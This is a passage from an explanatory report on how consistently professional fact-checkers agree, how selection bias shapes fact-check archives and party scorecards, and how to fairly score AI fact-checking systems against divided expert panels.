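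The 57 mismatched claims do not belong in the comparison. Snopes rated the claim about five deaths True and PolitiFact rated the claim about one death False, and those verdicts are consistent. The 13 differences in timing are also easy to accept, since the evidence had changed. But they show that the two organisations were not working independently, because PolitiFact's article on the DMX rumour cited the Snopes check from three days before.

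The 98 differences in rating systems are harder to judge as a group. If Snopes calls a photograph Miscaptioned and PolitiFact calls the caption False, they plainly agree. But different labels can also hide a disagreement about how severely to rate a claim, and the count of 98 does not distinguish such disagreements from differences in wording.

Of the explanations for a disagreement, "different focus" does the least to remove it. Fact-checkers who accept the same facts can still reach different verdicts because they disagree about which part of a claim matters most. False and Mostly False are close, but they are different answers for someone who only wants to know whether Congress gave itself a raise.

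The one case the researchers accepted as a contradiction is very similar. The two fact-checkers disagreed over whether Carson's "anyone" meant illegal immigrants or any American, and his sentence gives some support to each reading. He wanted the person deported, which normally happens only to non-citizens, but he also wanted the person's citizenship revoked, which is possible only for a citizen. Each fact-checker focused on a different part of the sentence's meaning. Another reviewer might have counted some of the 59 cases as contradictions too, or decided that Carson's was not one.

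An undergraduate worked out a reason for each of the 171 rating differences that remained after the researchers removed the mismatched claims. The lead author grouped the reasons into themes and assigned a theme to each case, and the other authors reviewed the labels and discussed any objections until everyone agreed. This is a reasonable way to find out why ratings differ but a weak way to count real conflicts, because everyone knew that the ratings differed and was looking for an explanation, and nobody tested whether a second team would sort the cases in the same way.

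They also checked only the disagreements for mismatched claims. A quarter of the program's matches on the test data were wrong, as were a quarter of the 228 disagreements (57). If a quarter of the 521 agreements were also mismatched, about 130 of them would be pairs of different claims that happened to get the same rating, which could easily happen because most claims in both archives are rated false. Removing the mismatches from the disagreements alone raises the rate of identical ratings to 521 out of 692, or 75%. Removing the estimated mismatches from the agreements as well would leave it at about 70%.

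The result is also easy to misquote because Altuncu and colleagues give the wrong percentage for the 228 cases in which the verdicts diverged. They write 6.5%, which is the share of claims that both organisations had checked. The correct figure is 30.4% of the matched claims.

### Giving every expert the same claims

All these comparisons depend on the small and unusual set of claims that two organisations both happened to choose. Allen and colleagues avoided that problem by hiring three experienced freelance fact-checkers and assigning them all the same 207 news articles to research. Facebook supplied the articles, which it had selected because they were about civic or health topics, because its software predicted that they might be misleading, or because they were spreading widely.

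The three fact-checkers began with 20 articles, spending up to half an hour on each, and discussed their larger disagreements with the researchers. The researchers judged these disagreements to be reasoned, not careless. The fact-checkers then assessed the remaining articles without communicating. For each article, they identified the central claim and labelled it True, Misleading, False or Not sure.

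All three fact-checkers gave the same label to 49.3% of the articles. Two agreed on another 42.0%, and each gave a different label on the remaining 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.38.

That looks much worse than the 70% for Snopes and PolitiFact, but it is harder for three people to agree than for two. When two out of three agree, only one of the three possible pairs matches. Counting pairs gives an agreement rate of about 63%, which is close to the rates from published fact-checks:

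| Comparison | Claims or articles | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Lim: PolitiFact and the Post | 77 | 64% |
| Lelo: five Brazilian fact-checkers, 2022 election | 142 | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues: Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 | 70% |
| Allen and colleagues: average pair of three freelancers | 207 | 63% |

The Brazilian figures come from Altuncu and colleagues' summary of a study by Lelo. The four rates are notably close, although they are not strictly comparable because the scales have different numbers of steps and the claims have different mixes of true and false. When researchers count only identical labels, professionals agree about two times in three, whether they work for large organisations or alone. The much higher and lower headline figures come from merging labels, correcting for chance or explaining the differences afterwards.

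Allen and colleagues' experiment also has weaknesses. The freelancers had no editors to challenge them and limited time for each article. They also had to decide what each article's central claim was, so some may have rated different claims. But the result was similar when the researchers repeated the exercise with four professional journalists. Both groups also rated each article on seven measures, including accuracy, reliability and objectivity, which the researchers averaged into a single score. The average correlation between raters' scores was 0.62 for the freelancers and 0.67 for the journalists.

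The whole freelance panel's average score correlated at 0.81 with the journalists' average score, so the two panels agreed more closely than two individuals did. This suggests that a good part of the disagreement comes from differences between individual fact-checkers, such as grading harshly or missing a source, and that these partly cancel out when several people's scores for the same article are averaged.

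*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) avoided many of the problems caused by messy claims and vague rating scales, but its experts still disagreed. The researchers, mostly from an evaluation organisation called Forum AI, took single factual claims from AI systems' answers to political questions and filtered out any that were compound or unspecific. Specialists with fact-checking experience then rated each claim true or false under a written standard, which told them to use "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted the claim and to give ambiguous claims the benefit of the doubt.

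On a test set of about 300 claims, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.51. The same project got an alpha of 0.83 when experts classified the type of source an answer cited, so careless work in general doesn't seem to explain the low figure for factual claims. About a fifth of the claims were false. If each expert also called about a fifth of them false, an alpha of 0.39 would correspond to raw agreement of around 80%.

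Wilde and colleagues asked the experts for their reasoning, and most of the disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can find the same speeches and resolutions and still disagree about whether they are enough to support "most".

The 80% rate may not hold for political claims in general, because these claims came from AI systems and politicians may be vaguer. Still, the result shows that a two-point scale and a clear rulebook are not enough to make experts agree.

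### Which claims divide experts

Fact-checkers disagree most about claims in the middle of the scale, and little about claims that are entirely made up. In many of the middle claims, the speaker has exaggerated a real fact, such as one award or one chamber's larger budget. Fact-checkers usually agree on the fact and that it was exaggerated, but differ over how much the fact should count. They also disagree over words with no fixed threshold, such as "most" or "serious", and words with two possible meanings, such as Carson's "anyone".

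Fact-checkers also seem to agree less on political subjects than on others. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, the average correlation between fact-checkers was 0.56 for the 109 political articles and 0.69 for the 98 others. Lower agreement on politics is unsurprising, but with about a hundred articles in each group, some of the gap could be chance.

Fact-checkers may agree least on the large political disputes that people most want settled. In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) read what the three main American fact-checking sites had published on whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has and what harm the national debt does. They found substantial differences in the questions the sites asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the sites agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt,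 and only PolitiFact had examined racism.

Marietta and colleagues compared coverage of a subject, not verdicts on identical claims, so their work cannot provide an agreement rate. Two sites might differ on the debt because they checked different statements about it. Their complaint is still reasonable, because a reader who wants to know whether the national debt is dangerous gets little help from learning that fact-checkers agree when they check the same sentence. The subjects also differ in kind. Measurements can show whether the climate is changing, but the consequences of the debt depend on forecasts and on what would have happened otherwise, and Uscinski and Butler thought fact-checkers should not rate claims of that kind.

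Nobody has directly measured how much fact-checkers would still disagree about politicians' claims if they judged the same claim on the same date, with the same evidence and the same scale, but existing studies allow a rough estimate. When two established organisations check the same claim, one appears to rate it true and the other false well under 1% of the time. Lee and colleagues found one such contradiction among their 749 matches, and Poynter found none among the roughly 70 statements in Lim's draft.

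Differences of emphasis and interpretation are more common. After removing the known mismatches, Lee and colleagues had 692 claims left. Their 59 differences in focus, plus the Carson case, make up about 9% of these. Counting all 98 differences in rating systems as real disagreements would raise the figure to 23%, but many of them clearly were not. The true share for Snopes and PolitiFact is probably closer to one in ten than one in four. Wilde and colleagues' experts differed on roughly one claim in five, even with only two labels to choose from.

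More research would not resolve most of the remaining disagreement, because the fact-checkers already have the same evidence. A shared convention would resolve some of it. If everyone accepted that "most states" requires a documented statement from more than half of them, the experts in that example would probably reach the same verdict. But their agreement would depend on a rule about how to use the word "most", and a different rule could have been just as reasonable.

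## Choosing a fair sample of claims

Most estimates of agreement between fact-checkers come from claims that the fact-checkers picked themselves. They tend to pick claims that are prominent and look wrong, so their archives contain few accurate statements and are not a fair sample of the claims people make. This selection bias hardly affects a reader who wants to know about one claim, but it can badly mislead anyone who uses the archives to compare politicians or grade an AI system.

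Whether a sample of claims is fair depends on the larger set it is meant to represent. Comparing the honesty of two parties requires a sample of what their politicians say, while testing an AI system requires a sample of what its users will ask about, which probably includes more rumours and fewer budget speeches. PolitiFact's archive is not a fair sample of either set.

### How a claim gets checked

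Most fact-checkers start by monitoring politicians and the media. At Full Fact (2025), one member of staff follows senior politicians through the morning's broadcast interviews. Others search newspapers, websites and social media, using AI tools to spot repeats of claims the charity has already checked. Staff then favour claims that come from powerful people, reach a large audience or could do harm. They usually choose a false statement by the prime minister on national radio over one by a councillor on local radio. They also consider whether readers have asked about a claim and whether they are covering the whole political spectrum.

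Fact-checkers choose claims for being suspicious as much as for being prominent. Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota blog, reported that Bill Adair, then PolitiFact's editor, said on television in 2009 that his staff checked statements they were curious about or thought were wrong. FactCheck.org's staff also start with statements they suspect are wrong, and drop those that prove accurate, according to *Our Process*. They give each party equal time, but this only balances what they read. If they find one party's statements twice as suspicious, they will probably write about that party more often, whether or not their suspicions are fair.

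Fact-checkers also often drop investigations that are inconclusive or uncover no misinformation, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, a study of Full Fact's output by Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026). They explain that this biases published work towards clear-cut falsehoods. An archive of such work will contain few claims for which "there is not enough evidence" is the right answer, so an AI system tested on it has few chances to earn credit for abstention (declining to give a verdict).

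As a result, fact-checkers publish few favourable verdicts. Lee and colleagues found that 11% of PolitiFact's fact-checks and 29% of those at Snopes ended in True or Mostly True. Snopes's reliance on reader interest may explain some of the difference. In the FACTors collection, 8% of verdicts were True, or 11% with Mostly True included, according to Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren's *Fact-check?*. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. By contrast, Wisconsin Watch answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 73.7% of its checks in the collection came out true. This suggests that editors' choices explain much of the low share elsewhere.

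The mix of claims also changes over time. Claims involving confirmed or suspected AI-generated material made up 24% of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues estimate that the share would have been 8% a year earlier. An AI system could score lower on a later test because that test contained more fake videos.

### How much the archives overlap

In Lim's study of the 2016 presidential candidates, only one in ten statements was checked by both PolitiFact and the Post. The 77 shared statements were 7% of PolitiFact's 1,178 checks and 24% of the Post's 325, so the share depends on which total is used. Lee and colleagues found an overlap of 6.5% between PolitiFact and Snopes. Correcting for matches their program missed or got wrong would raise that only to about 7%, judging by its test results.

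Fact-checkers who agree about what deserves attention may still overlap little, because there are far more claims than any of them can check. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The same method, applied to Lim's figures, gives 1,178 × 325 / 77, or about 5,000 checkable statements by the candidates, of which the two organisations together checked 1,426. The real total was probably well above 5,000, because the method assumes that the organisations chose independently and that every statement was equally likely to be checked. Both preferred prominent statements and read each other's work, which increases overlap and lowers the estimate.

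Overlap is much higher when fact-checkers are less limited by capacity. For example, the Post tried to list all of Trump's falsehoods, and its list covered about 77% of the Trump claims PolitiFact had faulted.

Fact-checkers concentrate on a small group of politicians. In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. A fifth of the members accounted for 90% of the checks, and most members had none. Senator Bernie Sanders had more checks than all the members from 22 states combined. The researchers warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may do poorly on obscure members if those members make different kinds of claims. Coverage below Congress is also patchy. The Duke Reporters' Lab's review of the 2022 elections, *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow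 politicians to elude scrutiny*, found that the established national organisations had not grown to match the size of the American political system.

### Two equally accurate parties

Readers often take a party's record with a fact-checker as a measure of its honesty. Suppose that two parties each make 1,000 checkable statements, of which 200 are false, and that a fact-checker rates everything it checks correctly but selects differently from each party:

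| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements checked | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| True statements checked | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Total checked | 140 | 130 |
| Share of checks rated false | 71% | 38% |

The base rate, the share of a party's checkable statements that are false, is 20% for both parties. Party A's scorecard still looks almost twice as bad as party B's, even though no verdict is wrong.

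The distortion is easiest to see in odds, the number of false statements for each true one:

odds on the scorecard = actual odds × (share of false statements checked / share of true statements checked)

For both parties, the actual odds that a statement is false are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The fact-checker is 10 times as likely to check a false statement as a true one from party A, but only 2.5 times as likely for party B. The scorecard odds are therefore 2.5 for party A and 0.625 for party B, or 71% and 38% false. Calculating the base rates from the scorecards requires those two multipliers, which fact-checkers don't publish.

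The fact-checker published 140 checks of one party and 130 of the other, so a critic who only counted checks would miss the problem.

### Whether selection differs by party

Critics have tallied PolitiFact's ratings by party almost since it began. In 2009 the political scientist John Sides counted a few dozen verdicts on claims about healthcare reform and found that Republican statements received the two worst ratings almost three times as often as Democratic ones. He acknowledged possible selection bias but concluded that opponents of the reform had been more dishonest, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In 2013 the Center for Media and Public Affairs, a research group at George Mason University, found that PolitiFact had rated Republican claims false three times as often as Democratic ones since the start of President Obama's second term, Washington Monthly (2013) reported. *PARTISAN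 TILT*, from the conservative media-monitoring site NewsBusters, reports that PolitiFact put 110 of its 130 checks of Republican officials in 2025 on the false side of its scale, compared with 13 of 45 for Democrats.

These tallies have at least three possible explanations. Republicans may make more false statements. PolitiFact's staff may be quicker to suspect a Republican's false statement, or more willing to publish a check that clears a Democrat. Or the staff may rate equivalent claims from the two parties differently. A tally of published verdicts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it leaves out every claim the staff passed over.

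PolitiFact's policy of checking the party in power more often could explain why it published more checks of Republicans in 2025, but not why it rated a larger share of their claims false. The 2013 tally was also worse for Republicans, though a Democrat was president at the time.

The formula can at least show how strong selection would have to be to explain the whole gap. In the 2025 figures, the odds of a false-side rating were 5.5 for Republicans and about 0.4 for Democrats. If both parties were equally accurate and the ratings were fair, PolitiFact's preference for checking false statements over true ones would have to be about 13.5 times as strong for Republicans as for Democrats. In the example with parties A and B, it was only four times as strong. Selection alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could explain a good part of it.

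The way PolitiFact chooses claims makes its scorecards hard to interpret. In *PolitiFact is not biased*, Holan (2018) wrote that if one party makes a series of inaccurate statements, her staff tend to check more of its statements. This is a sensible way to correct falsehoods, but it makes the sample depend on how inaccurate each party is, which is what readers want to measure. In reply to the 2013 criticism, Adair said that "we are journalists, not social scientists" and that PolitiFact did not claim to gauge which party lies more. That is a fair answer, but Holan also wrote that readers like the summaries of each politician's and party's ratings, and it is hard to see what they would use them for except to judge who is more honest.

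Greene and colleagues tested for one form of party bias, whether PolitiFact checks one party's members of Congress more often, by including members it had never checked. After adjusting for leadership posts, media coverage, social media activity and the quality of the sources members linked to, they found that Republicans and Democrats differed by 0.03 checks a year (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.16). The average member had 0.38 checks a year, and congressional leaders had about two more than other members.

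This is good evidence that PolitiFact did not check Republican members of Congress more often because of their party. But the researchers also conclude that selection is unlikely to bias measures built on fact-checks, which doesn't follow. They counted checks without separating true statements from false ones, so they could have missed the kind of selection in the example, where the two totals were almost equal. Their data also leave out presidents. PolitiFact had published 1,124 checks of Trump by 2025, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative website.

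In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for politicians' names in the statements examined in 35,014 fact-checks that PolitiFact and Snopes published between 2008 and 2023. False statements had 88% higher odds than true ones of mentioning a Democrat and 26.5% lower odds of mentioning a Republican.

The researchers recorded whom a statement mentioned, not who made it, so this result is not clear evidence that fact-checkers are hard on Democrats. For example, a false claim that John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, had rigged the polls counts as a mention of a Democrat, even though it attacked him. Chuai and colleagues also found that false statements were more likely to combine a Democrat's name with words expressing anger, contempt or disgust, and so leaned towards the Republicans. People may spread more false attacks on Democrats,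 or fact-checkers may be more inclined to investigate such attacks. As with the party tallies, choosing between these explanations would require a sample of unchecked claims.

### What people ask Grok to check

People can ask an AI system about a claim whether or not an editor finds it interesting, so Wack and Warren used such requests to study which claims people doubt. They took a random 10% of the replies on X in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true". This gave them 47,899 requests about 39,186 posts. After they removed deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 posts remained. Grok had given a clear verdict of true or false on 19,042 of these, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true".

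Grok rated 52.0% of the posts about politics and government as accurate, and between 49% and 58% of the posts on each other named topic. So by Grok's account, about half of what these users questioned was accurate, compared with roughly a tenth of what professional fact-checkers publish verdicts on.

X also has Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections and other users rate them. Volunteers had written at least one note on 15.6% of the 29,294 posts, but X displayed a note on only 3.3%. Its rules exclude from display any note that confirms a post is accurate, and volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on these posts. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true.

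The obvious weakness is that Grok supplied the verdicts. Wack and Warren had a second AI system, from Perplexity, judge 600 of the posts without seeing Grok's answers. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity is treated as correct and each request is counted separately, the estimated share of true claims is 50.2%, with a 95% interval from 46.3% to 54.3%. This is reassuring about the overall balance, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, but less so about individual posts. Two AI systems that rely on the same web pages may also make the same mistakes.

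The 51.4% also leaves out the 20% of answered posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict and the 2% it declined to judge. Professional fact-checkers disagree most about claims in the middle of the scale, so the posts that Wack and Warren left out are probably the ones where a second opinion would be most useful. People may also be more likely to delete false posts than true ones, in which case removing deleted posts would raise the true share. Claude, the AI system that Wack and Warren used to sort the data, classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or not really about accuracy, but excluding them raised the true share only to 53.2%.

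The results cover one platform, one AI system and two months. They describe only claims that users doubted enough to ask about, not everything they read or everything politicians say. But these claims are close to the right population for testing an AI system that answers questions on X.

### What selection does to a test

Suppose an AI system correctly identifies 90% of false claims and 70% of true ones. Its score depends heavily on where the claims come from:

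| Source of the claims | Share true | Always answering "false" | The AI system | The system's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| An archive like PolitiFact's | 11% | 89% | 88% | 0.49 |
| The median large fact-checker | 1.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.11 |

The system is equally good in all three rows, but as true claims become rarer, its accuracy rises while its kappa falls from respectable to almost worthless. On an archive like PolitiFact's, its accuracy is slightly lower than that of a program that answers "false" to everything. Changing the source of the claims could therefore make the same system appear to have improved or deteriorated. The simplest protection is to report the scores for true and false claims separately, since they stay at 70% and 90% in every row.

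When fact-checkers select statements differently for each party, a system can also score well by considering only the speaker's party. In the earlier example, a system could answer "false" for every statement by party A and "true" for every statement by party B. It would be right on 180 of the 270 checked statements, or 67%, compared with 56% if it always answered "false". On all 2,000 statements, it would be right only half the time. A system trained on the checked statements could learn this shortcut and do well on a test drawn from the same archive, even though the two parties are equally accurate.

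### Drawing a better sample

The cleanest remedy is for an evaluator to list every checkable statement in the full transcript of a debate or a month of speeches, pick some at random and have a panel research all of those picked. Fact-checkers would find much of this work dull, but it would cover statements that look obviously true, which are missing from their archives.

It would also take a lot of work. Checking 400 statements, 200 from each party, would take PolitiFact between three and nine months at the pace it reported in 2020. With a base rate of about 20%, the margin of error on the difference between the parties would be about eight percentage points, so the sample would still miss a modest difference in honesty. The evaluator must also decide which statements are checkable, and careful coders sometimes disagree about that. Greene and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers publish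 the statements they considered and their reasons for judging a statement checkable, so that others can inspect those decisions.

Dividing the statements into groups, or strata, before sampling makes better use of the money. Drawing a fixed number from each combination of party and topic prevents a sample of, say, mostly Republican claims about immigration and Democratic claims about healthcare. Greene and colleagues recommend that fact-checkers add a random sample of politicians stratified by state and seniority, which would bring in members of Congress whom PolitiFact has ignored.

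A purely random draw may also yield too few disputed claims to study disagreement well. If experts split on one claim in ten, a sample of 400 contains only about 40 disputed claims. The evaluator can instead sample unevenly and correct for it afterwards. For example, assistants could mark each statement as suspicious or ordinary before anyone researches it, and the evaluator could then draw half of the suspicious statements and a twentieth of the ordinary ones. Counting each suspicious statement 2 times and each ordinary one 20 times in the results restores the original proportions. However, one wrong verdict on an ordinary statement then counts as much as ten on suspicious ones.

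The same correction would not work on existing archives, because it requires knowing how likely each statement was to be selected. The example with two parties gives those chances, so counting each of Party A's 100 false statements as 2 and each of its 40 true ones as 20 brings back the original 200 and 800. PolitiFact's editors do not record how likely they were to pick a statement. At FactCheck.org, a claim that quickly proves accurate has almost no chance of publication, and weighting cannot restore a kind of claim that never appears in the archive.

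An evaluator cannot fix the problem by training a program to imitate fact-checkers' past choices of claims, either. According to *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021), a survey of the field, past lists of checked and unchecked claims are an unreliable guide to what deserves checking, because organisations lack the resources to check many worthwhile claims.

### Claims without a published verdict

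Even a perfectly representative sample is a poor test if the AI system has access to the fact-checkers' published verdicts. The verdicts may have been in its training data, or it may find them through a web search. Blocking the fact-checkers' websites makes the verdicts harder to find, but news articles and social media posts repeat them, and blocking has no effect on what the system learned in training.

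A safer approach is to use claims so recent that nobody has published a verdict. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, found that fact-checkers covered fewer than half of the prominent false or misleading narratives about an election. The checks they did publish came a median of four days after the narrative first appeared. An evaluator who collects claims on the day they appear and records the AI system's answers immediately will therefore usually finish before fact-checkers publish. A panel can then research the same claims and publish nothing until all its members have finished.

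Requests to Grok are a good source of such claims. Of the 968 posts in Wack and Warren's sample that eventually got a Community Note, only 5.7% displayed one before the first request. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request, while Grok typically replied in about a minute.

When the system answers quickly, the panel may later find evidence that did not exist at the time. The evaluator can ask the panel to judge each claim twice, first on the evidence available the day the system answered and then on the evidence available a month later. The evaluator can fairly grade the system's answer against the first verdict, and use the second to see how often a fair answer turned out to be wrong.

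New statements also often repeat old claims. Well over 50 times, Full Fact has seen people confuse the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases, which is higher because some patients are waiting for more than one treatment. If a politician makes the same mistake tomorrow, the statement will be new, but the correction has been online for years. Evaluators need to search for earlier checks of each claim and report the repeats separately, because recognising an old falsehood, though useful, is much easier than judging a new one.

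## Scoring an AI system against a divided panel

Once a panel has judged a fair sample of claims, evaluators usually combine its verdicts on each claim into one pooled label and count how often the AI system matches it. They then compare that figure with how often the fact-checkers match one another. This comparison favours the system, and can make one that is no better than a single fact-checker look better than all of them.

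### How a pooled label favours the system

Suppose that three fact-checkers rate claims as true or false, that each is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The majority is right when all three are right, or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Now add an AI system that is also right 80% of the time and makes its own independent errors. It matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

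0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738

The system is exactly as accurate as each expert, but an evaluator could truthfully report that it agreed with the experts 74% of the time, while they agreed with one another only 68% of the time. Many readers would conclude that the system had beaten the experts. Its score is higher because it was compared with the panel's majority vote, which cancels some individual errors, while the experts were compared with one another. A fourth human fact-checker of the same accuracy would also have scored 74%.

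The evaluator could make the opposite mistake by comparing each fact-checker with a majority that includes her own vote. The fact-checker would match that majority 84% of the time, because her vote helps decide it, and the equally accurate system would appear ten points worse.

The pooled label also limits how high a very accurate system can score. A system that was always right would match the majority only 90% of the time, while one that always agreed with the majority, mistakes included, would score 100%.

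### Holding out one human at a time

The simplest fix is to score humans against the same target as the system. With four fact-checkers, an evaluator can compare each one with the majority of the other three. In the example, each fact-checker then scores 74%, and the system's advantage disappears.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this idea to three collections of human ratings of software. In one, six people had rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on changes to their code) explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages that divided the raters most, GPT-4 reached an alpha of 0.63 with the median rating, while the raters reached only 0.40 with one another. When the researchers instead compared each rater with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, which was not statistically significantly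 different from GPT-4's 0.63. Over all 400 messages, the humans scored slightly higher than GPT-4, at 0.78 to 0.75.

A second problem arises when evaluators look separately at contested items. In the example with three fact-checkers, they split two to one on 48% of the claims:

| Claims | Two fact-checkers agree | The system matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous (52%) | 100% | 79% |
| Split (48%) | 33% | 68% |
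| All | 68% | 74% |

All the claims in the example are equally hard, and the system is right 80% of the time on both the unanimous and the split claims. It appears to be much worse than humans on the unanimous claims and twice as good on the split ones because the evaluator sorted the claims by whether the fact-checkers happened to disagree. This guaranteed that the fact-checkers would look inconsistent on the split claims.

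He and colleagues tested for this effect by putting a human in the AI system's place. Where raters disagreed most about how adequately a summary described its code, an AI judge appeared to lead the human baseline by 0.43. A held-out human rater in the same role led by 0.48 for Java programs and 0.39 for Python programs, so the AI judge's lead was not evidence of better judgement.

Their other control requires at least six raters. Three determine which items are contested, the other three supply the ratings for the comparison, and the researchers average the results over all 20 ways of dividing the six. With this control, GPT-4's lead on the contested commit messages fell to 0.03.

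Their results about particular AI models may not apply to political claims, because rating the clarity of a note about code is very different from checking a senator's statistics. The two distortions do carry over, since they come from the arithmetic of pooling and selection. The practical limit of small panels carries over too. Comparisons of published fact-checks usually involve two or three organisations, and holding out one of three leaves only two, whose median removes little of the individual error.

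He and colleagues also offer a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, for ranking several systems. It is 0 for a system that picks ratings at random in the proportions humans use them, and 1 for one that is as close to individual raters as they are to one another:

HCA = Σ w × (random distance − system's distance) / Σ w × (random distance − human distance)

Each distance is the average gap, in steps on the scale, from the individual human ratings. The weight w is the random distance minus the human distance, or zero if the difference is negative. Items on which the raters agree therefore count for more, and the most contested half of the commit messages received 17% of the weight.

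Weighting claims by how much the fact-checkers agree is sensible for comparing systems on clear claims, but it almost discards disputed ones. If three fact-checkers rated a claim False, Mostly False and Mostly True on PolitiFact's scale, and the random scorer used all six ratings equally often, the claim would have no weight. An evaluator who wants to know how a system handles disputed claims needs to report those results separately.

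### Scoring against one fact-checker at a time

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend that evaluators usually avoid pooling and instead score the system against each human separately, then average the scores. In the example with 80% accuracy, the system and the fact-checkers would all score 68%.

Pooling can even reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose that 90% of fact-checkers would give the same verdict on each of 40 clear claims, but only 55% would on each of 60 close ones. System A gives the majority's verdict on all the close claims and the opposite one on all the clear claims, while system B does the reverse:

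| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority of a very large panel | 60% | 40% |
| Average agreement with one fact-checker | 37% | 63% |

System B is more useful, but System A scores higher against the pooled label because matching a 55% majority earns as much credit as matching a 90% majority.

Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring an AI system against one human at a time if some items lack a single correct answer, or if an error on an obvious item differs in harm from an error on a borderline one. If neither condition holds, the evaluator should use ground truth. They prove that when ground truth is unavailable in this case, no panel size guarantees the right score, or even the right ranking of two systems.

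Whether members of Congress received a pay raise has a correct answer, but whether Republicans voted to "end Medicare" depends on a definition. Calling an obvious falsehood true probably does more damage than misjudging a borderline claim. Scoring a system against each fact-checker's verdict is therefore a reasonable default, although it measures agreement with fact-checkers and can still penalise a system for a correct verdict.

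The same researchers turn the score into a number of people. They call this a system's rater equivalence, and earlier called it survey equivalence. The evaluator sets one human aside, combines the verdicts of one, two, three or more others, and measures how well each combination predicts the verdict of the person set aside. Repeating this with different people produces a curve, and the system's equivalence is the size of the panel that matches its score. In the example, the curve looks like this:

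| Predictor | How often it is right | Agreement with another fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| One fact-checker | 80% | 68% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 74% |
| Majority of five | 94% | 77% |
| Majority of seven | 97% | 78% |
| Perfect system | 100% | 80% |

The AI system in the example scores 68%, so it matches one fact-checker. To match three, it would have to score about 90%. This comparison is easier to understand than an alpha, and it avoids the false impression in the first example because the system and the humans are scored against the same target.

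The result depends partly on how the evaluator combines the human verdicts, because a poor method lowers the panels' scores and so inflates the system's equivalence. Resnick and colleagues give a method and prove that it is optimal for one common way of scoring probabilities. The curve also needs a fairly large panel, since three fact-checkers allow comparisons only with groups of one or two.

### Tests for replacing a human

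Some evaluators want a yes-or-no answer about whether a system can do a human rater's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for this. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Hold out one rater. For each item, see whether the system or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts as a success for both.
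2. Calculate the system's success rate and the held-out rater's.
3. Test statistically whether the system's rate is higher than the rater's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the system's lower cost.
4. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The system passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The researchers suggest setting ε, the allowance, at 0.2 when the humans are experts, because experts are expensive, and at 0.1 for crowd workers. They also advise a smaller allowance when the humans agree poorly. In the example with three fact-checkers, kappa is only 0.36 if half the claims are true. With an allowance of 0.2 despite that low agreement, a system would need to be right only 47% of the time to pass, given enough claims, which is worse than tossing a coin.

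The coin would nearly always fail with 100 claims, which are too few to confirm such a narrow margin, but it would usually pass with 10,000. Even with an allowance of 0.1, any system that was right more than 63% of the time would pass. The allowance should be close to zero for professional fact-checkers, whose agreement is often modest.

A lopsided sample can also undermine the test. In one dataset they examined, humans had given 89% of the items the top score, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always gave that score would pass. PolitiFact's archive is equally lopsided. The researchers' remedy is to give more weight to items with rarer labels.

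The test also assumes that the same people rate many of the same items, but fact-checkers skip most of the claims their peers check. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the system's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the system passes if disagreement rises by clearly less than 10%. In the example with 80% accuracy, the system would have to be right more than 72% of the time, which is stricter than the first test but still below the fact-checkers' accuracy.

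The researchers checked the new test on images with known correct labels, using 45 combinations of AI model and prompting method. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The researchers recommend at least about 100 items and a human alpha of at least 0.2, because a system that answers at random can pass when human agreement is close to zero.

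Both tests reward a system for conforming to the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when raters choose between categories, the ideal system under their test always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong.

### Letting fact-checkers mark every defensible rating

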